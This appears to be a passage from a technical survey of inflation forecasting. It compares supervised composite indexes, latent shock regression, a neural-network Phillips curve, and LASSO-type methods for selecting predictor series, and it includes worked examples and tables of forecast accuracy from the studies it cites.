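Bańbura and Bobeica compared Phillips curves with two benchmarks based on past inflation, Atkeson and Ohanian's rule and the UC-SV model. The UC-SV model was slightly more accurate than the rule. Simple Phillips curves with a constant inflation trend did worse than both benchmarks in the years before the euro, before the financial crisis and after the debt crisis. Letting the trend move helped more than any change in the measure of slack. A trend that gives 5% weight to the latest quarter's inflation and 95% to the previous trend was enough. Some equations with a moving trend beat the UC-SV model most of the time, though usually by a small margin. Adding the output gap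 to an equation with past inflation improved its forecasts for most of the sample, while adding the unemployment gap often did not.

They also tried a model, based on work by Joshua Chan and colleagues, that uses unemployment and inflation data to estimate the natural rate of unemployment and trend inflation together. It beat the UC-SV model after the debt crisis, when equations using the ordinary unemployment gap failed. Like Jarociński and Lenza's model, it uses inflation to help measure slack, but it needs only one activity series.

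## Composites whose weights are fitted to inflation

Jarociński and Lenza's model lets inflation influence the estimated output gap, whereas the weights in a principal component depend only on how the activity series move together. Those weights would be the same if the forecaster wanted to predict stock prices. They are also the same for every horizon, as Gao and Tsay (2023) point out in *Supervised Dynamic PCA*, although a series that predicts inflation next quarter may be of little use for predicting inflation in two years.

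The component that explains the most variance is often not the best predictor. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (Hounyo and Li, 2026) gives the example of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. This gap is one of the more reliable predictors of output growth, but it ends up in a minor component because few series in a typical data set move with it. In the index Hamilton and colleagues built from two-year forecast errors, the second component predicted inflation better than the first at one month ahead in 1970–1996 and at six months ahead in 2015–2024.

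The alternative is to use supervised weights, which depend on how well each series has predicted inflation in the past.

### Partial least squares

Partial least squares is the simplest way to do this. It chooses the weights that maximise the covariance between the composite and the target. Let $x$ be the column of standardised series and $c$ the column of their covariances with next year's change in inflation. The composite $w'x$ has a covariance of $w'c$ with the target. As with principal components, the weights have to satisfy $w'w=1$, and the solution is

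$$w=\frac{c}{\sqrt{c'c}}$$

Each series gets a weight proportional to its covariance with the target. If four series A, B, C and D have covariances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, their weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 4/7.

Suppose A, B and C have correlations of 0.5 with one another and D is unrelated to them. The first principal component gives D a weight of zero. If the target has a variance of 1, the principal component explains 1.5% of it, while the partial least squares composite explains 16.4%. An ordinary regression on all four series would give D 8/11 of the total weight and explain slightly more, 17.5%, because it allows for the overlap between A, B and C, which partial least squares ignores. But ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more series than observations, whereas partial least squares still works because it needs only each series' covariance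 with the target.

To get a second component, a forecaster removes from every series the part that the first component explains, then repeats the calculation. The same method works for targets other than inflation. *The Aligned Economic Index & The State Switching Model* (2025), for example, uses it to build an index that predicts stock returns.

The calculation above assumes that the forecaster knows the covariances. In practice they come from a limited sample, and a useless series will have a positive or negative covariance with inflation by luck. Partial least squares gives it a weight with whichever sign would have helped. If $n$ series are unrelated to inflation and to one another, the first composite still explains a share of about

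$$\frac{n}{n+T}$$

of the variation in inflation over the $T$ observations used to estimate it. With 126 series and 60 quarters, that is 68%, all of it spurious. The first principal component of the same series would explain less than 2%. Real economic series share common movements, so they offer fewer independent chances to fit noise and the problem is milder, but it still grows with the number of series.

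### The three-pass filter and scaled principal components

Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt's three-pass regression filter is a more general version of partial least squares. It consists of three sets of regressions:

1. For each series, regress its values on the target, which here is the change in inflation over the following year. The slope $\varphi_i$ measures how closely series $i$ is tied to later inflation.
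2. For each date, regress the values of all the series on their slopes. The coefficient from this regression is the composite's value at that date.
3. Regress the target on the composite, and use the result to forecast.

The composite is high at dates when the series with large slopes are high. If the second regression has no constant, its coefficient is

$$F_t=\frac{\sum_i\varphi_i x_{it}}{\sum_i\varphi_i^2}$$

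so the weights are proportional to the slopes, as in partial least squares. The filter is more general because the first regression can use something other than the target. A forecaster who believes that wages drive inflation could put wage growth there, and the composite would then pick up whatever the series have in common with wages.

Scaled principal components, which Huang, Jiang, Li, Tong and Zhou proposed in 2022, make less use of inflation data. The forecaster regresses the target on each standardised series separately, multiplies each series by its slope, and takes the first principal component of the results. Series that predicted inflation well have a larger variance after scaling, so they get more weight. In the four-series example, D has a scaled variance of 0.16. The combination of A, B and C with the largest variance reaches only 0.02, so the first component consists of D alone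 and explains 16% of the target's variance.

This method is less prone to fitting noise than partial least squares because only the size of each slope matters. Reversing a slope's sign also reverses the sign of that series' loading in the principal component, so the two changes cancel. The signs of the weights therefore depend on how the series move together. A useless series can still get too much weight by luck, but the method can't also choose the sign that best fits past inflation.

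Irrelevant series still have some influence. With 60 observations, the slope of an irrelevant series is typically about 0.13 in either direction, and scaling the series by that slope gives it a variance of 0.017. A hundred such series have a total variance of 1.7, ten times that of D.

Gao and Tsay extend the method to lags by regressing the target on the current and past values of each series and taking principal components of the fitted values. Housing permits could then affect the composite after a year and factory hours after a month. But they have to estimate several coefficients for each series, while ordinary scaling requires only one.

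### How these composites have forecast inflation

In the most recent comparison, Hounyo and Li forecast US inflation from late 2011 to late 2024, re-estimating everything on the latest 60 quarters for each forecast. The table gives the MSE relative to that of an autoregression. The one-quarter forecast is for a quarter already under way.

| Composite | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
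|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Scaled principal components | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Partial least squares | 1.09 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.35 |

Partial least squares forecast inflation worse than the autoregression at every horizon. Hounyo and Li attribute its poor results in simulations to overfitting, which is very likely here too, with 1,555 predictors, 60 quarters and up to ten components. For unemployment, partial least squares did better than principal components at horizons of two quarters or more, and at eight quarters its relative MSE was 0.72, against 0.90 for principal components. So the method can work with the same predictors when they contain enough information about the target, but they apparently contained too little about inflation.

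Scaled principal components did much better, at least over the next two quarters. Ratios of 0.76 and 0.73 over 53 quarters are more than two standard deviations from equal accuracy, by the rough calculation used earlier, if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The ratios at four and eight quarters are within about one standard deviation. When Hounyo and Li also dropped weakly related series before extracting each factor, the ratios fell to between 0.60 and 0.81.

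But only 126 of the predictors come from FRED-MD, and the rest are returns on groups of shares in eleven countries and regions, so the results are hardly composites of economic activity. The test also uses revised data, includes no forecast based on unemployment, and has the autoregression as its only benchmark based on past inflation.

*Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment* (Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2017) compared many methods of forecasting changes in CPI inflation, with and without food and energy, including the three-pass filter. The methods that used many series forecast worse than an autoregression. The best forecasts came from an ARMA(1,1), which is the MA(1) model with one past change in inflation added. The same large data set did improve forecasts of industrial production and employment. Leroux and colleagues suggest that changes in inflation may be largely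 unrelated to anything in the data set, in which case the extra coefficients only add error. They also found that the best forecasting equations changed a lot over time, which is a particular problem for weights based on past predictive success.

Two studies report good results for extensions of scaled principal components. Gao and Tsay forecast the US CPI and four other targets with 123 monthly series, and found their version comparable to or better than ordinary and scaled principal components. Tu and Gao (2025), in *A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting*, forecast Chinese consumer and producer prices with 54 indicators from 1996 to 2019. Their method, which also drops weak series before scaling, generally beat the alternatives. The named alternatives in both studies are other ways of handling many predictors, so the results help in choosing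 between composites but don't show whether any composite forecasts better than past inflation alone.

### Latent shock regression

Bargman and colleagues tested a supervised composite against stronger benchmarks. They start from the idea that output gaps, expectations and oil prices are all imperfect measures of one unobserved force, the general pressure on prices. Their method, latent shock regression, estimates a composite $C_t$ of that pressure together with its effect on inflation over the following quarters:

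$$y_t=c+\sum_{\tau=1}^{F}\beta_\tau C_{t-\tau}+\epsilon_t,\qquad C_t=\omega_1x_{1t}+\dots+\omega_nx_{nt}$$

Here $y_t$ is the change in quarterly inflation. The weights $\omega_i$ combine the $n$ series into the composite, and the lag profile $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_F$ gives the composite's effect after one quarter, two quarters and so on. The effect of series $i$ after $\tau$ quarters is $\omega_i\beta_\tau$, so the series can differ in the size of their effects but not in the timing.

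Least squares can't estimate $\omega$ and $\beta$ in one step because they multiply each other, but it can estimate either one if the other is known. The solution alternates between two regressions:

1. Start with equal weights, compute the composite, and regress $y_t$ on its $F$ lags to get $\beta$.
2. Holding $\beta$ fixed, compute $z_{it}=\beta_1x_{i,t-1}+\dots+\beta_Fx_{i,t-F}$ for each series, and regress $y_t$ on $z_{1t},\dots,z_{nt}$ to get new weights.
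3. Recompute the composite with the new weights and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose there are two series with two lags each, all uncorrelated and with equal variances. An unrestricted regression gives coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2 for series A and 0.2 and 0.1 for series B. Starting from weights of 1 and 1, the first step gives $\beta=(0.3,\,0.15)$, and the second gives weights of 1.33 and 0.67. The products of the weights and $\beta$ are then 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which match the unrestricted coefficients exactly after one round. Only the products matter, because doubling all the weights and halving $\beta$ would leave the products unchanged.

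No step can worsen the fit, so the procedure normally converges. The problem is convex in $\omega$ and in $\beta$ separately but not jointly, so different starting weights could in principle lead to different composites. Bargman and colleagues, however, describe the problem as convex, which would guarantee a single best solution.

The advantage is that the model has few coefficients, with one weight per series, one coefficient per lag and a constant. The earlier example with three series and eight lags therefore has 12 coefficients, compared with 25 in the unrestricted regression. Separate direct regressions for each of the eight horizons would need 32 in total. With seven series, the model has 16 coefficients and the unrestricted regression has 57.

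The restriction worsens the fit if the series affect inflation after different lags. In the two-series example, suppose A affects inflation only after one quarter and B only after two, each with a coefficient of 0.4. No single lag profile fits both, so the best composite explains only half as much of the variation in inflation as the unrestricted regression.

To predict inflation eight quarters ahead, the equation requires today's value of the composite and its value in each of the next seven quarters. Bargman and colleagues assume that the composite returns gradually to its average, which adds one coefficient. If 80% of any deviation remains after each quarter, a composite that is now 1 point above average will be 0.8 points above it next quarter and 0.21 points above it after seven quarters.

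### What the latent shock test found

Bargman and colleagues ran latent shock regression on 3,968 combinations of variables, using US data from 1983 to early 2025. They forecast core PCE inflation one to eight quarters ahead, starting in 1999, and did not screen out bad combinations. For each combination, they compared the results with those of ordinary Phillips curve equations that used the same variables.

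The ordinary equations forecast better one and two quarters ahead, but latent shock regression was clearly better six to eight quarters ahead. This longer-range advantage could arise simply because an equation with fewer coefficients makes fewer mistakes, even if its variables are useless. The comparison therefore also used seven univariate benchmarks, including the MA(1), four autoregressions and a weighted average of past values.

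Latent shock regression beat all seven benchmarks in 12% of combinations at six quarters, 27% at seven and 45% at eight. For ordinary Phillips curves, the shares were 2%, 0% and 4%. If the nine methods ranked were equally good, each would come first about 11% of the time. Latent shock regression's share is close to that level at six quarters but well above it at eight. The test is also demanding, because a forecaster would not have known in advance which benchmark would do best.

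The 45% figure is much weaker evidence than it would be from independent trials, because the combinations share many variables and forecast the same inflation over overlapping years. If the composite happened to suit a few large movements in inflation, hundreds of combinations could succeed together. The figure also fell to 24% when Bargman and colleagues added an MA(1) term for the errors, which improved most of the other equations. For headline PCE inflation, the version with the MA(1) term beat all the benchmarks in 18% of combinations at seven quarters and 21% at eight.

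The gains were also small. At any horizon, at most about 3% of the combinations had an MSE at least 10% below the MA(1)'s, and no gain was significant at the 5% level. The F-test used is too strict because it treats the errors of the two forecasts as independent. With about 90 forecasts, the MSE must be about 30% lower for the gain to be significant. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, a test that accounted for it would require a reduction of about 14% for a single comparison chosen in advance.

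Some of the best equations passed that mark, but they were selected from thousands. The table lists the most accurate Phillips curve equation at each horizon, and all of these equations include the MA(1) term.

| Quarters ahead | Type of equation | Measure of activity or slack | MSE reduction against the MA(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | Change in output gap | 17.1% |
| 2 | Latent shock | GDP growth | 12.7% |
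| 3 | Latent shock | Change in industrial production growth | 20.5% |
| 4 | Latent shock | Industrial production growth | 15.9% |
| 5 | Ordinary | Output gap | 20.0% |
| 6 | Ordinary | Output gap | 17.6% |
| 7 | Latent shock | Output gap | 10.1% |
| 8 | Ordinary | Change in wage growth | 15.3% |

Latent shock regression usually forecast better at six and eight quarters, but even at those horizons the single best equation was an ordinary regression. Latent shock regression therefore does better with a typical combination of variables, which matters to a forecaster who can't tell beforehand which variables will work.

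Each combination contains only one measure of activity or slack. The other variables are controls: inflation expectations, oil prices, financial conditions, the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and in some versions separate indexes for consumer prices that change often and those that change rarely. Fewer than 1% of the combinations leave out all the controls, and every equation in the table includes either oil prices or at least one of the consumer price indexes. The test is therefore about how to combine different sources of price pressure. It does not show whether a composite of many activity series would forecast inflation better than the unemployment rate does.

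Combinations that included the unemployment gap or an output gap tended to do best six to eight quarters ahead, while GDP growth was more useful at shorter horizons. This suggests that activity affects inflation sooner than slack does. This difference also conflicts with the method's assumption that every series has the same lag profile, and Bargman and colleagues acknowledge that their variables may not suit the method. They recommend trying business surveys and financial market data, which have more similar timing.

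### A nonlinear composite

All of these composites are weighted sums, so a one-point change in a series always changes the composite by the same amount. Its effect on inflation, however, may vary. A rise in job vacancies might matter little when unemployment is high but a great deal when it is low. To allow for this, Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, a chain of simple functions whose coefficients the computer adjusts to fit inflation.

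The basic unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets it to zero if it is negative. With a single input $v$ and a threshold of 1, the unit computes $\max(0,\,v-1)$, so its output stays at zero until $v$ passes 1 and then rises one for one with $v$. Layers of such units can represent complicated relations, including those in which one series matters only when another is high.

An ordinary network would mix all the inputs, and nobody could identify a measure of slack inside it. Goulet Coulombe instead divides the inputs into groups and gives each its own part of the network, called a hemisphere. In the main version, the forecast is

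$$\hat\pi_{t+s}=\mu_t+\theta_t\,E_t+\gamma_t\,g_t+\zeta_t\,c_t$$

where $s$ is the number of quarters ahead. The gap $g_t$ comes from data on the labour market, industrial production and the national accounts. $E_t$ comes from surveys of expected inflation and from past prices, and $c_t$ from oil, gas and metals prices. The trend $\mu_t$ and the coefficients $\theta_t$, $\gamma_t$ and $\zeta_t$ depend only on the date. The gap is thus a supervised composite of activity, since the network builds it to help forecast inflation. The word "gap" is loose here, because $g_t$ need not be a deviation of output from trend.

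The network has more than two million parameters and is trained on at most about 240 quarters of data. To limit overfitting, Goulet Coulombe fits it to a random 85% of the sample and stops training when the forecasts for the other 15% no longer improve. Repeating this 50 times with different random splits and averaging the forecasts removes some of the remaining noise.

The test covers 2008 to the third quarter of 2021. With 2020 left out, the network's RMSE was 10% to 25% lower than that of an autoregression, or 19% to 44% lower in MSE. With 2020 included, the results were much less favourable, because the network treated the shutdown as an ordinary deep recession and forecast far too little inflation afterwards. Goulet Coulombe defends leaving that year out because an extended version, which also predicts the size of its own errors, signalled that the forecasts for late 2020 were unreliable.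 A forecaster could have used that signal at the time. But a plain average of the last ten years' inflation was among the closest competitors, and it did not need 2020 to be left out.

The network's main success was in 2021. Estimated on data up to 2019, it predicted annualised inflation above 4.5% from late 2020 onwards. Equations using unemployment underpredicted inflation because unemployment was still high. The network's gap relied mainly on weekly hours in manufacturing and an index of job advertisements, and hardly at all on GDP or unemployment. This agrees with Barnichon and Shapiro's finding that vacancies improve on the unemployment rate. An unsupervised linear composite of the same data stayed near or below zero throughout 2021, so the large data set alone does not explain the network's success.

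The network's estimates of how much each cause contributed to inflation are less certain. The 2022 draft attributes the upswing first to expectations and then to a large positive gap, while the published version (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) attributes it to the gap.

### When the weights chase past episodes

Supervised weights depend most on the periods when inflation changed most. Suppose that in 2021–23 both inflation and an activity series moved three times as much as usual. Each of those quarters counts nine times as much as an ordinary one in the covariance between the two series. The twelve quarters are 7% of a sample from 1983 to 2024, but they supply 41% of the covariance and so strongly affect the activity series' weight. If the forecaster also halves the weight on data for every ten years of age, as Bargman and colleagues do, their share rises to about two thirds.

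When weights are fitted to inflation, a series that happened to surge in 2021 will get a large weight, whether or not it would help predict the next rise in inflation. Principal component weights don't have this particular problem, although extreme activity data can distort them too. Bargman and colleagues found the pattern in their results, where the best equations all did reasonably well during the surge of 2021–23 but were uneven in other years. The predictors chosen by Hounyo and Li's method also shifted sharply in March 2020 and again in January 2023. They regard this as useful adaptation, but a forecaster can't know at the time whether a shift will last.

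The neural network is partly a counterexample. Its gap followed much the same path after the 2008 recession whether the estimation sample ended in 2007 or later, so that path was not simply the result of fitting the network to later inflation. However, the test in the 2022 draft ended before inflation peaked and fell, so it could not show whether the network would also have predicted the fall.

Bargman and colleagues suggest leaving out years like 2021–23 when estimating an equation for normal times, or giving volatile periods less weight. Either change would make the composite's weights steadier. But Phillips curve forecasts have beaten forecasts based on past inflation by the most in periods of large movements, such as the early 1980s, and a composite estimated only on quiet years would be based on little evidence about how inflation behaves in such periods.

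## Choosing which series go in: LASSO and related methods

Partial least squares and scaled principal components usually give a useless series a small weight, but they keep it in the composite. A hundred such series can together add a lot of noise, so a forecaster may do better to leave most of them out.

### When more series make the index worse

Adding a series always improves an average if its noise is independent of the other series' noise and no larger. In practice it is often larger. Suppose ten series respond equally to a common factor and each has independent noise with a variance of 1. The noise in their average has a variance of 0.10. Adding ten more series whose noise has a variance of $v$ changes this to

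$$\frac{10+10v}{20^2}=\frac{1+v}{40}$$

which is above 0.10 whenever $v$ is above 3. If $v$ is 5, doubling the number of series raises the noise variance to 0.15.

Boivin and Ng (2006) argue in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?* that large data sets tend to grow in a harmful way. A researcher starts with the best series in each category, such as total industrial production, and then adds series that follow the common factor less closely and share more of their noise with those already in the index.

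To measure the damage, they simulated 12,150 kinds of data set, each a thousand times. Every data set had 20 to 60 clean series, up to 15 very noisy ones, and up to 60 whose noise was correlated with that of the clean series. According to a curve fitted to the results, adding very noisy series improves the estimated factors until there are about 11 of them. Further ones reduce the gain, which disappears at about 22, although they simulated no more than 15. Series with correlated noise made the estimates worse.

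A second simulation shows how a large data set can obscure the factor that predicts the target. Two factors drive the data, and the target depends only on the weaker one. A single factor estimated from the 20 relevant series missed 28% of the predictable variation in the target. A single factor estimated from 100 series missed 84%, because it mostly followed the stronger one. Keeping two factors from the 100 series reduced this to 25%, so the large data set still contained the information, but one factor was not enough to capture it.

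Boivin and Ng then used 147 US monthly series to forecast twelve months ahead, from 1971 to 1997. The noise in 115 of them had a correlation above 0.5 with the noise in another series, and for two broad stock price indexes the correlation was 0.99. They dropped the series whose noise most resembled another's, which left 71. A stricter version of this rule left 33. The table gives forecast errors relative to those of an autoregression with four lags. The last column averages the results for four measures of real activity: industrial production, personal income, manufacturing and trade sales, and employment.

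| Series used to estimate the factors | CPI | PCE deflator | Real series |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 147 | 0.734 | 0.832 | 0.759 |
| 71, chosen using the whole sample | 0.745 | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| 33, chosen using the whole sample | 0.740 | 0.843 | 0.723 |
| 71, chosen again at each date | 0.771 | 0.874 | 0.743 |
| 33, chosen again at each date | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.752 |
| 60 on output, jobs, trade and consumption | 0.789 | 0.863 | 1.003 |
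| 46 on prices, money, interest and exchange rates | 1.024 | 1.075 | 0.632 |

Inflation forecasts based on 33 series were about as accurate as those based on all 147, but the 33 were chosen using correlations over the whole sample. When Boivin and Ng chose the series again at each date, as a forecaster would have to, the CPI forecasts were clearly worse than with all 147.

The largest gain was in forecasts of real activity, and it came from the 46 price and financial series. Their common factor predicts output well but is a minor factor in the full data set, where real series outnumber price and financial ones. It did not improve inflation forecasts, probably because the equation already included past inflation.

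### An index that changes its members

A forecaster can also choose series by how well they predict inflation. Webb and Rowe (1995), in *An Index of Leading Indicators for Inflation*, did this for core CPI inflation, well before most work with large data sets. According to the Stock and Watson survey, they started with 30 candidates and kept the seven most correlated with inflation a year later over a 48-month window. The selection could change as the window moved forward. The index beat an autoregression over 1970–1994, but Webb and Rowe did not report enough to show how it did after 1983, when forecasts based on past inflation became much harder to beat.

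Forty-eight months is a very short window for this because it contains only about four separate one-year inflation rates. With four independent observations, the sample correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed series is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Among 30 candidates unrelated to inflation or to each other, the seventh best would typically have a correlation of about 0.77 in absolute value. Overlapping months add some information, so the problem is not quite this bad. A longer window would have let in fewer series by chance, but it would also have been slower to drop a series that had stopped working.

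### How the LASSO drops series

Choosing series one at a time also ignores overlap: if one measure of factory output passes the test, ten similar ones probably will too. The LASSO, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, considers all the series together. The name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". It chooses coefficients to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(y_t-\sum_{i}\beta_i x_{it}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i}|\beta_i|$$

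where $y_t$ is the target, here a future change in inflation, and the $x_{it}$ are standardised series. The left-hand term is the usual squared error. The other is a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

If the series are uncorrelated, the solution depends only on each series' least-squares coefficient $b_i$:

$$\hat\beta_i=\operatorname{sign}(b_i)\,\max(|b_i|-\lambda,\;0)$$

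This rule, known as soft-thresholding, moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero. With least-squares coefficients of 0.50, 0.20 and −0.08 and a penalty of 0.10, the LASSO coefficients are 0.40, 0.10 and 0. These give a composite with supervised weights of 80% on the first series and 20% on the second. (Some authors leave out the ½ in front of the squared error, which makes the threshold $\lambda/2$.)

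The exact zeros come from the shape of the penalty. Moving a coefficient away from zero by a tiny amount $\delta$ improves the fit by about $|b_i|\delta$ and adds $\lambda\delta$ to the penalty, so the coefficient leaves zero only if $|b_i|$ is above $\lambda$. Ridge regression uses a squared penalty, which grows in proportion to $\delta^2$. This is negligible for a tiny move, so every series stays in.

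When the series are correlated, there is no such simple formula. A computer can cycle through the series, each time applying soft-thresholding to the part of the target that the others leave unexplained. A series that repeats information already in the equation has little left to explain, so it usually drops out.

### Setting the penalty

The number of series LASSO keeps depends on $\lambda$. In the example, a penalty of 0.25 would keep only one series and a penalty of 0.05 would keep all three. Many researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They leave out part of the data, fit the equation to the rest with various penalties, and see which penalty predicts the omitted part best. This needs care with one-year inflation because the outcomes overlap. Those for January and February share eleven months, so leaving out January while keeping February barely tests the equation.

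The penalty with the lowest cross-validation error tends to be too small to exclude useless series. A common alternative, the one-standard-error rule, uses the largest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* reports simulations with four true predictors. The LASSO selected exactly those four in a median of 0.7% of attempts with the lowest-error penalty and 37% with the one-standard-error rule.

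An information criterion avoids cross-validation by adding a fixed penalty for each series included. The extended Bayesian criterion increases the penalty when there are more candidates, since more of them will fit well by chance. With 488 months and 124 candidates, a common version requires the first series to reduce the unexplained variance by about 2.2%, compared with 1.3% under the ordinary Bayesian criterion.

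### Two repairs

The LASSO shrinks useful coefficients as much as useless ones. In the example it cut the largest coefficient from 0.50 to 0.40, although there was little doubt that the series belonged. The adaptive LASSO, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, divides each series' penalty by the size of an initial estimate of its coefficient. With a base penalty of 0.02, the thresholds for the three series are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.25, and the coefficients become 0.46, 0.10 and 0. In the simulations with four true predictors, the adaptive LASSO found the right four in a median of 84% of attempts under the one-standard-error rule.

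The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the LASSO, which helps when series are nearly identical. Suppose two series are identical and their LASSO coefficients add up to 0.40. The LASSO can put all of that on one series or split it in any proportion, because the fit and the penalty are the same in every case. The ridge penalty grows with the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 0.16 if one series gets everything and 0.08 if they share equally, so the elastic net splits the coefficient evenly. The elastic net is also useful when there are more series than observations, because the LASSO can't select more series than there are observations.

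### Forecasting inflation with the LASSO

Stock and Watson's survey describes a test by Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian, who forecast US CPI inflation a year ahead from 30 predictors over 1983–2003. The LASSO's RMSE was 3% lower than that of a forecast from a single principal component, which had an RMSE 20% lower than an autoregression's. Stock and Watson find the 20% gain surprisingly large and attribute it to the weak benchmark and a test period that includes 1983. *Estimating High-Dimensional Time Series Models* reports that the adaptive LASSO forecast quarterly US inflation significantly better than traditional benchmarks.

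Results from Brazil were more mixed. In *Forecasting Brazilian Inflation with High-Dimensional Models*, Medeiros, Vasconcelos and de Freitas (2016) forecast two price indexes. LASSO-based equations had the smallest errors at short horizons. At long horizons an autoregression was best, though not by a significant margin. The LASSO mostly selected series on government debt and money and rarely selected unemployment or production, which Medeiros and colleagues take as evidence against a Phillips curve in Brazil.

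Another paper from the same year is easy to mistake for a forecasting success. Berriel, Medeiros and Sena (2016), in *Instrument selection for estimation of a forward-looking Phillips Curve*, apply the LASSO to an equation that Sena (2016), in *Instrument Selection and Identification of Macroeconomic Equilibrium Conditions*, writes as

$$\pi_t=w_f\,E_t[\pi_{t+1}]+w_b\,\pi_{t-1}+\kappa\,mc_t+\varepsilon_t$$

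Here $E_t[\pi_{t+1}]$ is the inflation that firms expect next quarter and $mc_t$ is their marginal cost, which stands for economic activity. Nobody observes the expectation directly. Economists can use actual inflation instead, but it also contains surprises, which would bias the estimates. They therefore predict next quarter's inflation from earlier data, called instruments, and use that prediction.

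The LASSO selects the instruments. Berriel and colleagues find that its selections can perform well compared with the usual hand-picked set if the instruments are not too weak. In Sena's application to US data, expected inflation has a larger coefficient than past inflation. These results concern how accurately economists can estimate $w_f$, $w_b$ and $\kappa$, and don't show whether the equation predicts inflation better than unemployment or past inflation does.

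### Selecting series before extracting a factor

One option is to use the LASSO only to choose which series enter a principal component. In *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors* (2006, published 2008), Bai and Ng call the chosen series targeted predictors. In the simpler of their two approaches, they regress future inflation on four lags of inflation and one candidate series at a time, and keep the candidates with large enough t-statistics. They then forecast as usual, using principal components of the series they kept. The lags matter because a series that only repeats past inflation adds nothing to the forecast.

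A test at the 5% level would still select about six of 126 series with no predictive power, and it could select a whole group of similar series. Bai and Ng's other approach ranks the candidates with the LASSO or the elastic net, which take the overlap between them into account. Averaging the selected series afterwards makes the forecast less dependent on any one coefficient.

Bai and Ng found that factors from fewer, better-chosen series improved on ordinary factor forecasts at every horizon. Inflation one month ahead, which is very volatile, needed the strictest selection. Series on housing starts and interest rates helped at all horizons, but the other selected series changed with the horizon and the period. They conclude that forecasters should not hold the set of series fixed. More recently, Hounyo and Li found that dropping weakly related series also improved their scaled principal components.

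A forecaster can also apply the penalty to the factor's loadings, which measure how strongly each series moves with the factor, by soft-thresholding them. For example, a threshold of 0.10 changes loadings of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.05 to 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0. The index then contains three series instead of four, which makes it easier to interpret. However, this selection depends only on how the series move together, so a series that predicts inflation well but moves independently of the others will drop out.

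Boivin and Ng tried giving poor series less weight instead of removing them. Giving less weight to noisy series worsened the CPI forecasts, from 0.734 to 0.831. Giving less weight to series with correlated noise again helped inflation less than other targets. It left the CPI forecasts almost unchanged, at 0.743, although factors built with these weights beat the ordinary factors for about 65% of the 147 series.

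### Boosting with multiple testing

The boosting method from the 2026 paper builds an equation one series at a time. It tests every candidate separately, adds the one with the largest t-statistic, and then tests the rest again with that series in the equation. It stops when no remaining candidate exceeds the threshold, which rises with the number of candidates. For 200 candidates, a standard correction for repeated testing would require a t-statistic of about 3.7 instead of 2. Retesting helps keep out near-copies, because a second measure of housing permits explains little once the first is in the equation.

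The paper tests this on US CPI inflation with 200 quarterly series and 36 forecast dates. The table shows the MSE of forecasts of average inflation over the next one, two or four quarters, relative to a forecast that inflation will stay at the latest quarter's rate. The selected equations do not include past inflation. SCAD is a method whose penalty stops rising once a coefficient is large.

| Method | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
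|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting with multiple testing | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| LASSO, minimum-error penalty | 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| LASSO, one-standard-error penalty | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Adaptive LASSO, minimum-error penalty | 0.64 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| SCAD | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Autoregression with four lags | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The LASSO did poorly beyond one quarter. The one-standard-error rule, which was very useful in the simulations, almost never selected any series here, so its forecast was just an average of past changes. The minimum-error rule did even worse when the target was the change in inflation during a single future quarter. Over the same 36 forecast dates, its RMSE relative to the benchmark was 0.869 for the next quarter and 1.293 for the quarter after that. For the later quarter, its MSE was 67% above the benchmark's, even though it selected only 1.25 series on average.

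One reason may be that the test re-estimates the selected coefficients by least squares, which removes the LASSO's shrinkage. A series is more likely to be selected when chance makes its estimated coefficient too large, and shrinkage would have corrected some of this error.

Boosting looks much better, but "no change from the latest quarter" is a weak benchmark. Suppose inflation followed the MA(1) model with $\theta=0.66$, Stock and Watson's estimate for the GDP price index after 1984. Atkeson and Ohanian's four-quarter random walk, which uses only past inflation, would then have relative MSEs of about 0.73, 0.65 and 0.62 at the three horizons. Boosting's advantage over those figures is small, and it comes from 36 quarters, which contain only nine separate years.

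The results also depend heavily on how many past changes in inflation the equation includes. Adding the latest change lowered boosting's relative MSE one quarter ahead from 0.62 to 0.57, on a slightly shorter estimation sample. Adding a second change raised it to 1.23. For average inflation over four quarters, adding the second change raised the relative MSE from 0.53 to 1.67. A forecaster choosing the number of lags in advance could easily have chosen the worse specification.

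### Broken adaptive ridge

Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, get exact zeros from a chain of ridge regressions. After each regression, they divide every coefficient's squared penalty by the square of its latest estimate. A small coefficient therefore faces a larger penalty in the next round, shrinks further, and faces a larger penalty still. A large coefficient settles down almost unchanged. For uncorrelated standardised series, the limit is

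$$\hat\beta_i=\frac{b_i+\operatorname{sign}(b_i)\sqrt{b_i^2-4\lambda}}{2}\quad\text{if } |b_i|\ge 2\sqrt{\lambda},\qquad\text{otherwise } 0$$

With $\lambda=0.0036$, the threshold is 0.12, and the coefficients of 0.50, 0.20 and −0.08 become 0.49, 0.18 and 0. The LASSO also dropped the third series, but it cut the other two coefficients to 0.40 and 0.10.

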